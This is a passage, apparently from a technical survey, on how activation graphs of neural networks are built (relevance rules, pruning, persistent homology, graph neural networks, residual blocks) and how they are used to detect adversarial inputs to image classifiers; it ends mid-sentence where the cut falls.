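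This rule does reflect that C switched off, but it also has the same convergence that Sixt and colleagues found in the αβ-rule. Nwaigwe and colleagues build the graphs for their three large networks from only the last few layers, where this convergence has had few layers over which to develop.

The third rule produces what Ben Hmida and colleagues call an inference provenance graph. The name comes from computer security, where analysts use audit logs to reconstruct which process opened which file. The graph keeps every activated unit and labels the links between them with the learned weights. Ben Hmida and Khan specify that a unit stays in the graph if the size of its activation is at least a threshold τ.

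With τ = 0.05, the first input gives a graph with nodes A, B and C and links labelled 0.3 and −1. The second input gives a graph without C, and therefore without either link. The labels keep their signs but are the same for every input, so only the set of nodes and the activations stored at them can vary. Raising the threshold to τ = 0.2 removes C from the first graph too, which leaves both graphs with the same nodes and no links.

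| Rule | Links A–C and B–C, first input | Links A–C and B–C, second input |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times weight, absolute value | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.48 and 0.9 |
| LRP relevance | 2r and −r | 0 and 0 |
| Provenance graph, τ = 0.05 | 0.3 and −1 | No links, because C is missing |

Ben Hmida and colleagues kept all active units because they saw a problem in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who had used LRP to select the units critical to a prediction. That selection leaves out any unit that LRP scores as irrelevant, and an attack may well act through some of those. The objection is reasonable, but keeping all active units means the graph also includes some that had no effect on the answer.

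### Which links survive pruning

Even a few layers produce too many links for most summaries. The last three layers of Nwaigwe and colleagues' large networks have 4,096, 1,000 and 10 units, with about 4.1 million links between them. The researchers rank the links by relevance and keep the top 1%, or about 41,000. They took the idea from brain research, where analysts also keep only the strongest neural connections.

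If the ranking from highest to lowest is taken literally, strongly negative relevances fall at the bottom. The link from B to C, whose relevance is −r, would be among the first links pruned, so the graph would lose the suppression that the relevance rule records.

A single cut-off for the whole graph can also remove all of a layer's links. In one of Nwaigwe and colleagues' small networks, the largest relevances were close to the input, so pruning removed every link into the output layer for both clean and attacked images. A detector that relied on those links then had nothing to compare.

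Goibert and colleagues avoid this by keeping the same fraction of links in each layer they select. Their criterion is also close to the opposite of Nwaigwe and colleagues'. They keep the links that training strengthened least, those for which

|W_vu| − |W_vu at the start of training|

is below a cut-off. They call such links under-optimised and suspect that attacks make use of them. Suppose training moves one weight from 0.05 to 0.9 and another from 0.4 to −0.42. The first has grown by 0.85, so its link goes. The second has grown by only 0.02, so its link stays, even though training reversed its effect. "Under-optimised" is a doubtful description of a weight like that.

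This selection depends only on the network, so the graphs of all inputs have the same links and differ only in the link weights. The relevance rule selects links separately for each input. To align the resulting graphs, Nwaigwe and colleagues record a zero wherever an input's graph lacks a link.

### Convolutions: one node per position or one per channel

In a fully connected layer, each weight belongs to one link. A convolution reuses its few weights, called a kernel, at every position, so the graph's builder has to choose between two ways of representing it.

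The first writes the convolution out as a large matrix with many zeros. Goibert and colleagues give an example with a 3 by 3 picture and a 2 by 2 kernel. The kernel has 10 and 20 in its top row and 30 and 40 in its bottom row. It fits into the picture in four positions, and each position becomes a row of the matrix, with one column per pixel:

| Position of the kernel | Weights for pixels 1 to 9 |
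|---|---|
| Top left | 10, 20, 0, 30, 40, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Top right | 0, 10, 20, 0, 30, 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 0, 30, 40, 0 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 0, 30, 40 |

The four weights have now become sixteen links. If the pixels have the values 1 to 9, the links into the top left unit have weights of 10, 40, 120 and 200, which add up to the unit's sum of 370. From here on, the layer works like a fully connected one. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in a small area, needs a separate rule. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton use that activation as the value of the pooled node.

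The matrix keeps every position, but it grows quickly. A convolution with 64 input channels, 64 output channels, a 3 by 3 kernel and a 32 by 32 grid of positions has 36,864 weights. Written out as a matrix, it has 65,536 output units with 576 incoming links each, or nearly 38 million links. The exact number is slightly lower because units at the edges of the picture have fewer links. The matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries if all its zeros were stored.

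The second representation makes each channel a single node. The same layer then has 128 nodes, counting input and output channels, and 4,096 links. Ben Hmida and colleagues store each channel's whole grid of activations at its node, which preserves their positions, although the links don't encode them. Ben Hmida and Khan instead store three numbers: the mean, the L2 norm and a measure of how many activations are zero. These stay the same if the activations are rearranged within the grid. For example, a 2 by 2 grid with a 4 in one corner and zeros elsewhere has a mean of 1, a norm of 4 and three zeros, whichever corner the 4 is in.

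Each link between channels also needs a single value that combines all the weights of a kernel. A kernel that detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour has weights of 1 and −1, so their mean would be 0 and the link would look unimportant. A norm would give a large value but lose the signs of the weights.

Using channels as nodes requires much less computation and storage, but still a substantial amount. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Ben Hmida and Khan measured graphs with an average of 2,330 nodes and about 109,000 links. Each graph occupied 5.3 MB and took 16 to 21 seconds to extract. (Earlier in the paper they report 15 to 25 milliseconds per image when processed in batches, about a thousand times less, but they refer to tens of seconds when discussing the measurements.) For now, they consider the method suited to analyzing incidents afterward, not to checking inputs as they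 arrive. The average number of nodes was the same for all three attacks they measured, and the number of links varied by less than 0.2%, so a graph's size alone is of little use in identifying which attack produced it.

Nwaigwe and colleagues left the convolutions of their large networks out of the graphs to save time. These graphs therefore cannot show where in the convolutional layers an attack first took effect. Skip connections are a separate difficulty because they need links that jump over layers.

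### Counting links

The simplest summary of the graph is the degree of each node, which is normally its number of links. Nwaigwe and colleagues instead define degree as links out minus links in, so a node with five links in and two out has a degree of −3. Degree is informative only after pruning that depends on the input, because in an unpruned fully connected graph all units in a layer have the same degree, whatever the input.

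They also calculate an importance for each node:

I(v) = Σ_u 1 / 2^d(v,u),

where d(v, u) is the length of the shortest path between v and u. A node with many close neighbours scores high. However, they use a link's relevance as its length, which makes strongly relevant links long. A neighbour at the end of a link with relevance 1 adds 1/2 to the score, while one at the end of a link with relevance 3 adds only 1/8. This seems to be the reverse of what the word "importance" suggests.

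### Persistent homology

A node's degree depends on the pruning threshold. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton wanted a summary that covers all thresholds, because the information that decides a class may be spread over many weak activations that pruning at a single threshold would delete. They used persistent homology, a method from topology that tracks how an object's shape changes as a threshold moves. Its zero-dimensional form, which nearly all of this work uses, tracks only which parts of the graph are connected.

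The procedure starts with the nodes and no links. It adds the links one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, and records the link weight whenever two separate parts merge. To see it at work, add a unit D to the earlier example, with weights of 0.2 from A and 0.4 from B. On the first input the links, with absolute values, are A–C 0.6, B–C 0.5, A–D 0.4 and B–D 0.2:

| Link added | Weight | Effect |
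|---|---|---|
| A–C | 0.6 | A and C merge |
| B–C | 0.5 | B joins them |
| A–D | 0.4 | D joins them |
| B–D | 0.2 | None, because B and D are already connected |

The record, called a persistence diagram, is the list 0.6, 0.5, 0.4. On the second input, the weights are 0.48, 0.9, 0.32 and 0.36, and the diagram is 0.9, 0.48, 0.36.

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, point out that these lists need no topology to compute. The links that cause a merger form a maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all nodes without a loop and has the largest total weight. Standard algorithms find it in little more time than it takes to sort the links. Comparing two inputs is just as simple. Sort both lists and compare them entry by entry:

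distance² = (1/N) Σ_i (w_i − w′_i)².

For the two lists above, the distance is about 0.175.

This simplicity depends on building a separate graph for each pair of neighbouring layers, as Lacombe and colleagues do. Gebhart's 2017 paper and Goibert and colleagues join the layers into one graph. Goibert and colleagues also count a part from the moment its first link appears, so each part in a diagram has a starting and an ending weight, and the number of parts varies between inputs. For parts that never merge, and so have no end, Goibert and colleagues record an infinite value, whereas Gebhart used the weight of the weakest link to keep distances between diagrams finite. Goibert and colleagues also object that computing persistence over an entire network is too slow for larger networks, which is one reason they prune first.

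The B–D link closed a loop, and the zero-dimensional form ignores loops. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton give the reason that nobody has a clear interpretation of loops in terms of classification. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025), which uses the same graphs and spanning trees, gives a weaker reason, that a two-layer graph cannot contain a loop, which the loop A–C–B–D–A disproves.

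More seriously, the list does not record which link had which weight. On the first input, unit C's links have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and C fires. If A had an activation of about 1.67 and B one of 0.6, the weights would be swapped, to 0.5 and 0.6, and the sum would be −0.1. C would not fire, but the persistence diagram of its two links would be the same.

Applying the method layer by layer goes back to *Neural Persistence* (2018), which used only trained weights and no input. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) lists a later paper by Girrbach and colleagues that connects the resulting measure to the variance of the weights. If a similar connection holds for activation graphs, a simple statistic of the link weights might work nearly as well as a persistence diagram.

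### Graph neural networks

Ben Hmida and colleagues consider degree and similar statistics insufficient, so they use a graph neural network that learns its own summary of the graph. Each node starts with a list of features, such as its activation. In each round, the network combines the features of each node's neighbours, often by averaging, and uses the result to update the node's own features. After three rounds, a node's features can depend on nodes up to three links away. Ben Hmida and Khan's detector runs three rounds with 128 features per node, then averages the features over all nodes before classifying the graph.

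The message C receives depends on how the activations are averaged. In the example, A and B have activations of 2 and 0.5 on the first input and 1.6 and 0.9 on the second. The plain average is 1.25 for both inputs, so C would receive the same message. If the network first multiplies each activation by its link's learned weight, the averages are 0.05 and −0.21, which preserves the sign that decided the outcome. C's own activation, stored at its node, would differ between the two inputs with either method.

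A standard graph neural network requires every node to have the same number of features. This suits fully connected layers, where each node holds one activation. In a convolutional network, the size of a channel's activation grid can differ between layers, so Ben Hmida and colleagues use a heterogeneous graph neural network, which treats nodes from different layers as different types.

A learned summary is harder to interpret than a count or a list. Ben Hmida and colleagues apply an attribution method to the graph neural network itself to find out which nodes matter. The scores explain why the detector labelled a graph as attacked, but they don't directly explain why the image classifier, a separate network, chose the wrong class.

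Some detectors use graphs that are not meant to represent a classifier's whole computation. One example is the graph of internal signals in *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for transferring a detector from one classifier to another.

### Graphs of a whole class

The graphs so far describe one input each. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), an early alternative, builds graphs that describe what the inputs of a class have in common. It uses the 1.2 million images of ImageNet to build them for InceptionV1, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The paper calls these attribution graphs, a name that now mostly refers to a different kind of graph for language models.

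Summit uses channels as nodes. For each picture and layer, it takes the largest activation in each channel and marks the strongest channels until they account for 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how many pictures of a class each channel was marked for. To find the links, it applies the relevant slice of a kernel to one channel of the previous layer and takes the largest value in the resulting grid of contributions as that channel's influence. For each channel, it records links to the five most influential channels in the previous layer, then counts how many pictures of the class each link was recorded for.

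The full graph has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand links. Summit reduces it to a readable size with Personalized PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. Channels score high if they were marked for many pictures and have heavily weighted links to other high-scoring channels. The final graph keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer, up to 7.5% of the layer's total score. The ranking takes about 30 seconds per class.

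For the tench, a yellow-brown fish, the graph contained a channel that responds to hands holding a fish, with links from earlier channels for scales, fish and people. Training photographs of tench often show an angler with the fish, so the network could plausibly have learned to use hands as a shortcut. An attribution map for a single photograph could have highlighted the fingers without showing that the pattern was common to the class.

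Summit picks the largest value, which leaves out suppression more completely than taking the absolute value does. In the example, A contributes 0.6 or 0.48 to C and B contributes −0.5 or −0.9, so A ranks first on both inputs, even though B switched C off on one of them. The counts also describe a typical picture of the class, and an attacked picture may differ in ways the class graph cannot show.

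Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, combine the two approaches by measuring how far the graph of one input is from the average graph of each class. Their definition covers one layer at a time. The nodes are the n units of layer l and the m units of the next layer, and every unit in the first group has a link to every unit in the second. The weight of the link from u to v is

G(x)_uv = W_vu × a_u(x),

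with its sign, so the graph is simply an n by m table of numbers. For each class c, MAGDiff is the distance between this table and the mean table of the training examples in c:

MAGDiff(x)_c = √( Σ_u Σ_v (G(x)_uv − mean G_uv)² ).

An input to a ten-class network therefore has ten distances. Arnal and colleagues use these distances to test whether a batch of new data differs from the training data. They restrict their experiments to fully connected layers, although the definition also covers convolutions written as matrices.

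Keeping the sign makes little difference here because ReLU activations are never negative and the weights are fixed, so a link inside the network never changes sign from one input to another. If the first input in the example were the class average, the second would be √(0.12² + 0.4²), or about 0.42, away from it, with or without absolute values. The sign matters when a summary adds up a unit's incoming links or, like a persistence diagram, does not record which link each value came from.

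The fixed weights have a further consequence. Because the weight W_vu is the same in both tables, the formula simplifies to

MAGDiff(x)_c = √( Σ_u (a_u(x) − mean a_u)² · Σ_v W_vu² ).

This is an ordinary distance between two lists of activations, in which units with larger outgoing weights count for more. The links no longer appear in it. A program can calculate every graph in this section from the activations and the trained weights, so the graphs contain no information about the input that the activations lack. They can only make some of the information in the activations easier to find. Ben Hmida and Khan argue that their graph does this because it captures dependencies between layers that single-layer methods miss. They leave to future work experiments to separate the contribution of the links from that of the activations stored at the nodes.

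## Reducing a residual block to one node

An activation graph is easiest to build when each layer passes its activations only to the next one. In residual networks such as ResNet18, skip connections need links that jump over layers. Representing each residual block as a single node avoids these links and makes the graph a simple chain. However, the node merges the block's input x with the output F(x) of its inner layers, and the two can have opposite signs.

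### Links that jump over layers

Programs often store a graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node. Each entry is the weight of the link from the row's node to the column's node. Take a residual block with an input x, one inner layer h and an output y = x + F(x), followed by another layer n. With the nodes grouped by layer, the matrix looks like this:

| From | To x | To h | To y | To n |
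|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | W₁ | I | 0 |
| h | 0 | 0 | W₂ | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | W₃ |
| n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

W₁ and W₂ are the trained weights inside the block, and W₃ contains the weights of layer n. I is the identity matrix, which links each unit of x to the matching unit of y with a weight of 1. Without skip connections, only the cells just to the right of the diagonal would contain weights, but the skip connection fills a cell one place further right. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) describes the same pattern in the matrix that represents backpropagation. All the weights still lie above the diagonal, because no link runs backwards.

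Skip connections also make relevance harder to pass back. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) assigns relevance to whole routes through a network. For plain feed-forward networks, it assumes that a layer's relevance depends only on the layer above, because these networks have no skip connections. For more complicated networks, it defines a separate table of shares for each pair of variables.

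### The reduction step by step

Replacing a residual block with a block node takes four steps:

1. Run the network and record y, the block's output after the addition.
2. Make y the value of a single node.
3. Delete the inner layers, along with the skip connection and all other links inside the block.
4. Link the node to the nodes for the preceding and following blocks.

Consider a block with 64 channels, a 32 by 32 grid of positions and two convolutions with 3 by 3 kernels. The table compares four ways of drawing it, not counting the nodes for its input:

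| Representation of the block | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|
| One node per unit, with F(x) and the sum kept apart | 196,608 | More than 70 million |
| One node per channel, with F(x) and the sum kept apart | 192 | 8,320 |
| One node per channel of the sum | 64 | 4,096 |
| One block node | 1 | 1 |

Reducing each residual block to one node leaves ResNet18 with a graph of eleven nodes and ten links. Eight nodes represent the blocks, and the other three represent the first convolution, the final pooling and the output. A compromise is to keep one node per channel of each block's sum, which shrinks the graph less but can still show channels responding differently to an attack.

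The new links have no obvious weight. Two layers of trained weights and a skip connection with a weight of 1 lie between one block's output and the next, and no single number in the network represents all three.

### What the sum hides

Suppose one unit of a block has x = 3 and F(x) = −2. The block node records only the sum, 1, and not the separate contributions of +3 from the skip connection and −2 from the branch (the layers that compute F). A unit with x = 1 and F(x) = 0 would give the same value, although its branch adds nothing.

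Now suppose an attack moves F(x) from −2 to −2.9, so the node drops from 1 to 0.1. The node would also drop to 0.1 if F(x) stayed at −2 and x fell to 2.1. The node has the same value whether the change arises inside the block or comes from an earlier one.

The preceding node can sometimes be used to recover F(x). With an identity skip connection, x is the previous block's output, so F(x) = y − x. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) point out this relation in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*. The subtraction works only if both nodes store their complete activations. It also fails where the ReLU after the addition has replaced a negative sum with 0. If x = 3 and the recorded output is 0, F(x) could be any value at or below −3.

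Slopes can cancel too. Sixt and colleagues give the derivative of a residual block, leaving aside the final ReLU, as

∂y/∂x = I + ∂F/∂x.

For a single unit with ∂F/∂x = −0.9, the block's slope is 0.1. Raising x by 0.1 raises the skip connection's contribution by 0.1 and lowers the branch's by 0.09, so y rises by only 0.01. A small slope for the block therefore doesn't mean the branch is insensitive to its input.

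Two blocks in a row have the derivative

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁,

where J₁ and J₂ are the derivatives of the two branches. The four terms correspond to four paths: through neither branch, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. Every further block doubles the number of paths, so ResNet18 has 2⁸ = 256, while a chain of block nodes shows one. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured how much gradient such paths carry in a network with 110 layers and 54 blocks. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of branches on a path. Most of it came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep, although more than 95% of all paths pass through 19 to 35 branches, with about two layers in each.

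### Dividing relevance at the addition

LRP has to divide the relevance R of the sum between the skip connection and the branch. A proportional rule gives

R_skip = x / (x + F(x)) · R and R_branch = F(x) / (x + F(x)) · R.

In the example, the skip connection receives 3R and the branch receives −2R. After the attack, the sum x + F(x) is 0.1 and the shares are 30R and −29R. The shares still add up to R, but each has grown at least tenfold in magnitude relative to R, even though x is the same and F(x) has changed by less than half.

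How much this matters depends on how the attack changes R. If LRP uses the proportional rule throughout a ReLU network, it equals gradient times input, so R is y times the slope of the logit with respect to y. With a slope of 2 in both runs, R is 2 before the attack and 0.2 after it. The shares are then 6 and −4 before the attack and 6 and −5.8 after it, which describes the change well.

Other rules in the layers above can break this connection between R and y. With α = 1 and β = 0, a unit that supplies the only positive contribution to the unit above receives all of that unit's relevance, however small its own activation. If R stays at 2 for this reason, the shares change from 6 and −4 to 60 and −58.

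The ε-rule limits the growth but loses relevance. With ε = 0.1, the shares after the attack are 15R and −14.5R, so half of R disappears. *REACH* (2026), a study of networks that estimate the state of radio channels between vehicles, preferred gradient times input partly because the chain rule passes the gradient through the addition without dividing by the sum. In that application, the sum also approaches zero when the radio signal fades and both paths carry little energy.

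Otsuki and colleagues avoid the small denominator by using absolute values:

R_skip = |x| / (|x| + |F(x)|) · R and R_branch = |F(x)| / (|x| + |F(x)|) · R.

They also considered giving each side half, and sending no relevance through skip connections that leave their input unchanged. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how long equipment will keep working, uses the equal split. It calls this the LRP-0 rule, although that name normally refers to the proportional one. The table lists the share of the skip connection first and that of the branch second:

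| Rule | Before: x = 3, F(x) = −2 | After: x = 3, F(x) = −2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3R and −2R | 30R and −29R |
| Proportional, ε = 0.1 | 2.73R and −1.82R | 15R and −14.5R |
| Absolute values | 0.6R and 0.4R | 0.51R and 0.49R |
| Equal split | 0.5R and 0.5R | 0.5R and 0.5R |
| Nothing through the skip connection | 0 and R | 0 and R |

The absolute-value rule is stable, but it gives the branch a positive share even though the branch lowers the sum. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) proves that dividing relevance according to non-negative quantities, such as absolute values, gives every unit relevance of the same sign as the output, while signed quantities can produce both signs. The rule's stability also makes it a poor indicator of this attack, because the branch's share rises only from 0.4R to 0.49R when the node loses 90%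 of its activation.

Sending all the relevance through the branch is harder to defend, because the branch receives all of it even when F(x) = 0 and the branch contributes nothing. Otsuki and colleagues chose the absolute-value rule for all skip connections after preliminary experiments on ResNet-50, and their later comparisons also favoured sending relevance through the skip connections. Their complete method also rounds the scores to a few levels, because the unrounded maps concentrated too much on irrelevant regions. It outperformed the existing methods they tested on measures that add or remove high-scoring pixels and track the output.

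The method of Otsuki and colleagues guarantees that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but this does not answer the objection of Sixt and colleagues. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 also conserves relevance, yet it loses information about the predicted class. Otsuki and colleagues use this rule inside the blocks, and their split at the addition is also non-negative, so it adds no negative shares that could counteract the loss.

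*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) also reports that adding separately calculated scores for the skip connection and the branch produces visible artefacts if the two sets differ in magnitude. Its method therefore normalises both sets before adding them.

### How existing studies treat residual networks

Several studies of adversarial inputs use residual networks, but few explain how they represent the skip connections. One that records whole blocks is by Jamil, King and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. The table compares it with four studies of activation graphs:

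| Study | Network | What the graph or record contains | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Hmida and colleagues | ResNet18 | Channel nodes, with four layers labelled "ResnetBlock" | Not mentioned |
| Ben Hmida and Khan | ResNet-20 | Channel nodes recorded at module boundaries | Treatment not stated |
| Goibert and colleagues | ResNets for CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Last convolutional and linear layers | Link weights not stated |
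| Jamil and colleagues | ResNet-50 | On or off state of units in 17 ReLU layers | Apparently merged into the block outputs |
| Nwaigwe and colleagues | InceptionResNetV2 | Three added dense layers | None in the graph |

Ben Hmida and colleagues come closest to using block nodes. Their four "ResnetBlock" layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 nodes, one per channel. Each layer apparently covers two of the eight residual blocks, and therefore four paths. With the other listed layers, the graph has up to 1,600 nodes before the class outputs. Their general method links each layer to the ones before and after it, but they do not say which weights label the links between "ResnetBlock" layers, which are several convolutions apart. The number of channels also doubles from one "ResnetBlock" layer to the next, so subtracting one layer's nodes from the next layer's cannot recover a branch's contribution.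 The repair method changes the activations of these nodes, so it cannot correct a branch separately from its skip connection.

Ben Hmida and Khan record activations with forward hooks, code that runs whenever a module produces its output. Their ResNet-20 has nine residual blocks. One node per channel of each block's output would give 336 nodes, but the reported graphs average 2,330, so they must include layers inside the blocks. It is less clear how the graphs represent the addition. Programmers usually write it as a plain plus sign, which is not a module, so a hook cannot record the sum directly. The sum appears only in the output of the next module, usually a ReLU. Ben Hmida and Khan acknowledge that the level of detail depends on how the programmer divided the network into modules.

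In an appendix, Goibert and colleagues limit their simple layer-by-layer matrix to networks "without any shortcuts". Their algorithm loops over all pairs of connected layers, so it can include skip connections, but they do not say what weight such a link should have. Their rule selects links by how much their weights increase during training. An identity skip connection has a weight of 1 before and after training, so its increase is 0 and it is kept only if the cut-off is above 0. For a ResNet32 whose initial weights were not available, they instead kept the links with the smallest final weights, which would probably exclude a link with a weight of 1. For the two ResNets in their main experiments, they kept only the last convolutional and linear layers, which leaves out nearly all the residual blocks anyway.

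Jamil and colleagues use a different kind of graph. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are the nodes, and a link connects two regions that share a face. Jamil and colleagues identify a region by recording a 1 for each active ReLU unit and a 0 for each inactive one, which gives about 6.3 million bits for ResNet-50.

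They state that the network has 17 ReLU layers, but it applies ReLU 49 times, once at the start and three times in each of its 16 blocks. The sizes they list match the block outputs. For example, 802,816 is 56 × 56 × 256, the size of an output in the first group of blocks. They probably counted 17 because common implementations define one ReLU module per block and use it three times, so a recording program may keep only the last result.

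If the record omits the inner ReLUs, inputs from different regions can have the same bits. The attack in the example also leaves the bit unchanged, because the block's outputs, 1 and 0.1, are both positive. The bit would change only if F(x) reached −3.

The results of Nwaigwe and colleagues on InceptionResNetV2 provide no evidence about how to represent a residual block, since their graph contains none.

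### When a block node is a valid unit for intervention

Although a block node doesn't show the two contributions separately, it can still be used for interventions. In ResNet18, the next branch and the next skip connection both start from y, so later layers receive information from earlier ones only through y. Replacing y and running the remaining layers therefore has a well-defined effect. The replacement must be inserted where the original value was recorded, either before or after the ReLU. If another connection bypassed the node, earlier layers would still influence later ones through that connection.

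Copying all of y from a clean run into an attacked run is valid but uninformative. All later activations then match the clean run, so the network makes its clean prediction no matter which block the experimenter chooses. To find where the attack took effect, the experimenter must copy less, such as a few channels or F(x) alone.

The choice of what to set to 0 can reverse the conclusion about whether the block matters. In the attacked run, x = 3, F(x) = −2.9 and y = 0.1. Setting the block node to 0 changes y by only 0.1, so it seems unimportant. Setting only F(x) to 0 raises y to 3. Removing only the skip connection's contribution leaves −2.9, which the ReLU turns into 0.

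Veit and colleagues deleted one branch at a time from their 110-layer residual network, so that y = x + F(x) became y = x, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most deletions made no noticeable difference. Deleting the branch of a block that reduces the grid size had a modest effect. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Even with ten branches removed, the residual network's error rate was only about 0.2. Veit and colleagues attribute this robustness to the number of paths that remain, since deleting one branch leaves half of the network's paths intact.

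These results do not show that a block node is unimportant. Setting an entire block node to zero also cuts the skip connection, so the later layers receive no information about the picture, much as in the damaged VGG network. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs is also weak evidence about a single attacked one, for which one branch may determine which of two nearly equal logits is larger.

### Keeping each branch separate in transformers

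Residual connections are also standard in transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), a paper on training methods, emphasises that they pass both a block's input and the block's own addition on to later layers. Researchers who analyse transformers often keep these additions separate. Standard transformers have no ReLU after the addition, so the activations after n branches are exactly

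y_n = y_0 + F_1(y_0) + F_2(y_1) + … + F_n(y_{n−1}),

where y_0 represents the initial token. A graph can give every term its own node, and contributions of +3 and −2 remain visible as two numbers. Apart from a final normalisation step, each logit is a weighted sum of these activations, so an analyst can calculate how much each branch adds to it directly. No division by a small total is needed. This separation isn't universal, however. Otsuki and colleagues note that an earlier version of LRP for transformers ignored the residual connections.

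The residual networks that Veit and colleagues tested also had no ReLU after the addition, so the same formula applies to their blocks. In ResNet18, the ReLU after each addition can set the whole sum to zero, including what earlier branches contributed. An analyst can still record x and F(x) separately at each block, but cannot add up the branches' outputs to get the final activations.

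## What activation graphs reveal about adversarial inputs

Most experiments on adversarial inputs and activation graphs have the same design. Researchers attack a trained classifier, build a graph for each clean and each attacked input, and try to tell the two groups apart. They usually succeed, so attacks cause detectable differences in the graphs. These differences tend to be clearest when the attack changes the input a lot. Few experiments test whether the differences are related to the classifier's wrong answer.

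### Early comparisons of paths

Gebhart and Paul Schrater trained a small network to read MNIST's handwritten digits. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to push each of 50 digits into each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 450 attacked images. In each image's graph, they kept the strongest 1% of links per layer, then used persistent homology to pick out the connected parts that stayed separate over a wide range of link weights. These parts had many more links in attacked images. A detector that counted the links correctly classified 96.9% of a set of 450 attacked and 450 clean images. On a second set of attacks, which made the network confidently wrong, the detector was 98.4% accurate and missed no attacked images. These attacks also distorted the images more, by 3.54 on average compared with 1.83 for the first set.

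The result depended heavily on how long a part had to persist before the detector included it. With a minimum persistence of 0.1, the detector missed 10 of the 450 attacked images in the first set. With a minimum of 0.05, it missed 158. Gebhart compared these settings on the test images themselves, so 96.9% is the best of several attempts and probably overstates how well the method works.

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, traced predictions backwards through larger networks. The trace starts at the unit for the predicted class and keeps the smallest set of links whose contributions add up to at least half of that unit's value before the nonlinearity. It then repeats this step for every unit those links come from. If a unit receives contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the trace keeps the links supplying 4 and 3. If it receives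 6, 5 and −8, the trace keeps only the link supplying 6. The path therefore leaves out suppression, even when, as with the −8 here, it has the largest effect on the unit.

For each class, Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of all correctly classified training images. They then measured how much of a new image's path lay inside the merged path of its predicted class. The share was almost always 1 for clean digits and mostly lower for attacked ones. When they traced paths from the class with the second-largest logit, attacked images overlapped more with that class's merged path than clean ones, because the second-ranked class for an attacked image is often its true class.

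A linear detector that combined both measurements was tested against five attacks. Its AUROC was 91 to 95% on a digit network, 82 to 86% on AlexNet (an early ImageNet classifier) and 82 to 89% on ResNet-50. For nearly every attack on AlexNet, the detector worked about as well using only the three final fully connected layers as it did using the convolutional layers too.

Other researchers built tools for inspecting paths by eye. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extract what they call a datapath, the smallest set of units that preserves the network's prediction. In one case, an attack made the network classify an image of a panda as a monkey. The attacked image's datapath separated from the clean panda image's at one layer and joined a real monkey image's at a later layer. Cao and colleagues say the "root cause" was that the network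 failed to detect the outline of the panda's ear and falsely detected a monkey's face.

The units in a datapath are enough to produce a prediction, but comparing two datapaths cannot by itself show that the units in which they differ caused the predictions to differ. Many units also have similar roles, so one image can have several datapaths. To keep random differences from hiding the real ones, the extraction method favours datapaths that share channels, but this preference may partly determine the layer where two datapaths separate.

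*Bluff* (Das, Park et al., 2020) compares many images at once and varies the strength of the attack. For each layer of InceptionV1, it lists the channels that respond most strongly to the original class, to the target class and to successfully attacked images. When PGD made the network classify diamondback snakes as vine snakes, an attack of strength 0.1 activated 28 channels that were not important for either class, and one of strength 0.5 activated 9. The count fell from 42 to 16 for ambulances classified as street signs, and from 29 to 8 for pandas classified as armadillos.

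Das and colleagues conclude that weaker attacks rely on a large number of unrelated features. However, their tool selects a fixed number of channels per layer for each attack strength. A lower count of unusual channels under stronger attacks may only mean that more of the selected channels belong to the two classes' usual sets, which would be expected if a stronger attack makes a picture resemble its target more closely. Das and colleagues suggest blocking the unusual routes as a defence, but they leave testing how deleting channels affects the prediction to future work.

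### Links that training barely changed

Many networks stay accurate after losing most of their links. Goibert and colleagues therefore hypothesised that clean inputs depend on a few well-trained links, while attacks spread through the under-optimised rest. To look for evidence of this, they built graphs from only the links whose weights grew least during training, a fraction q of each selected layer. They chose q for good detection, and it ranged from 2.5% on MNIST to 30% on CIFAR-10, so the selected links can be a large part of a layer.

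They attacked four classifiers: two small networks called LeNets (for MNIST digits and pictures of clothing) and two ResNets (for house numbers and CIFAR-10). They used the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks and the black-box Boundary attack. For each input, they computed the persistence diagram of the selected links. A support vector machine trained only on the diagrams of clean inputs then flagged inputs whose diagrams did not fit. Training without attacked examples is realistic because a defender rarely knows the next attack in advance.

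Goibert and colleagues compared this method with two established detectors. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) uses the distances between an input's activations and those of its nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance from an input's activations to the class averages, adjusted for how activations normally vary. Persistence diagrams gave a higher AUROC than both detectors on three of the four classifiers under every attack tested. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the results were about equal.

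For the house-number ResNet under a PGD attack with ε = 0.01, they also measured how much each detector gains from attacked training examples:

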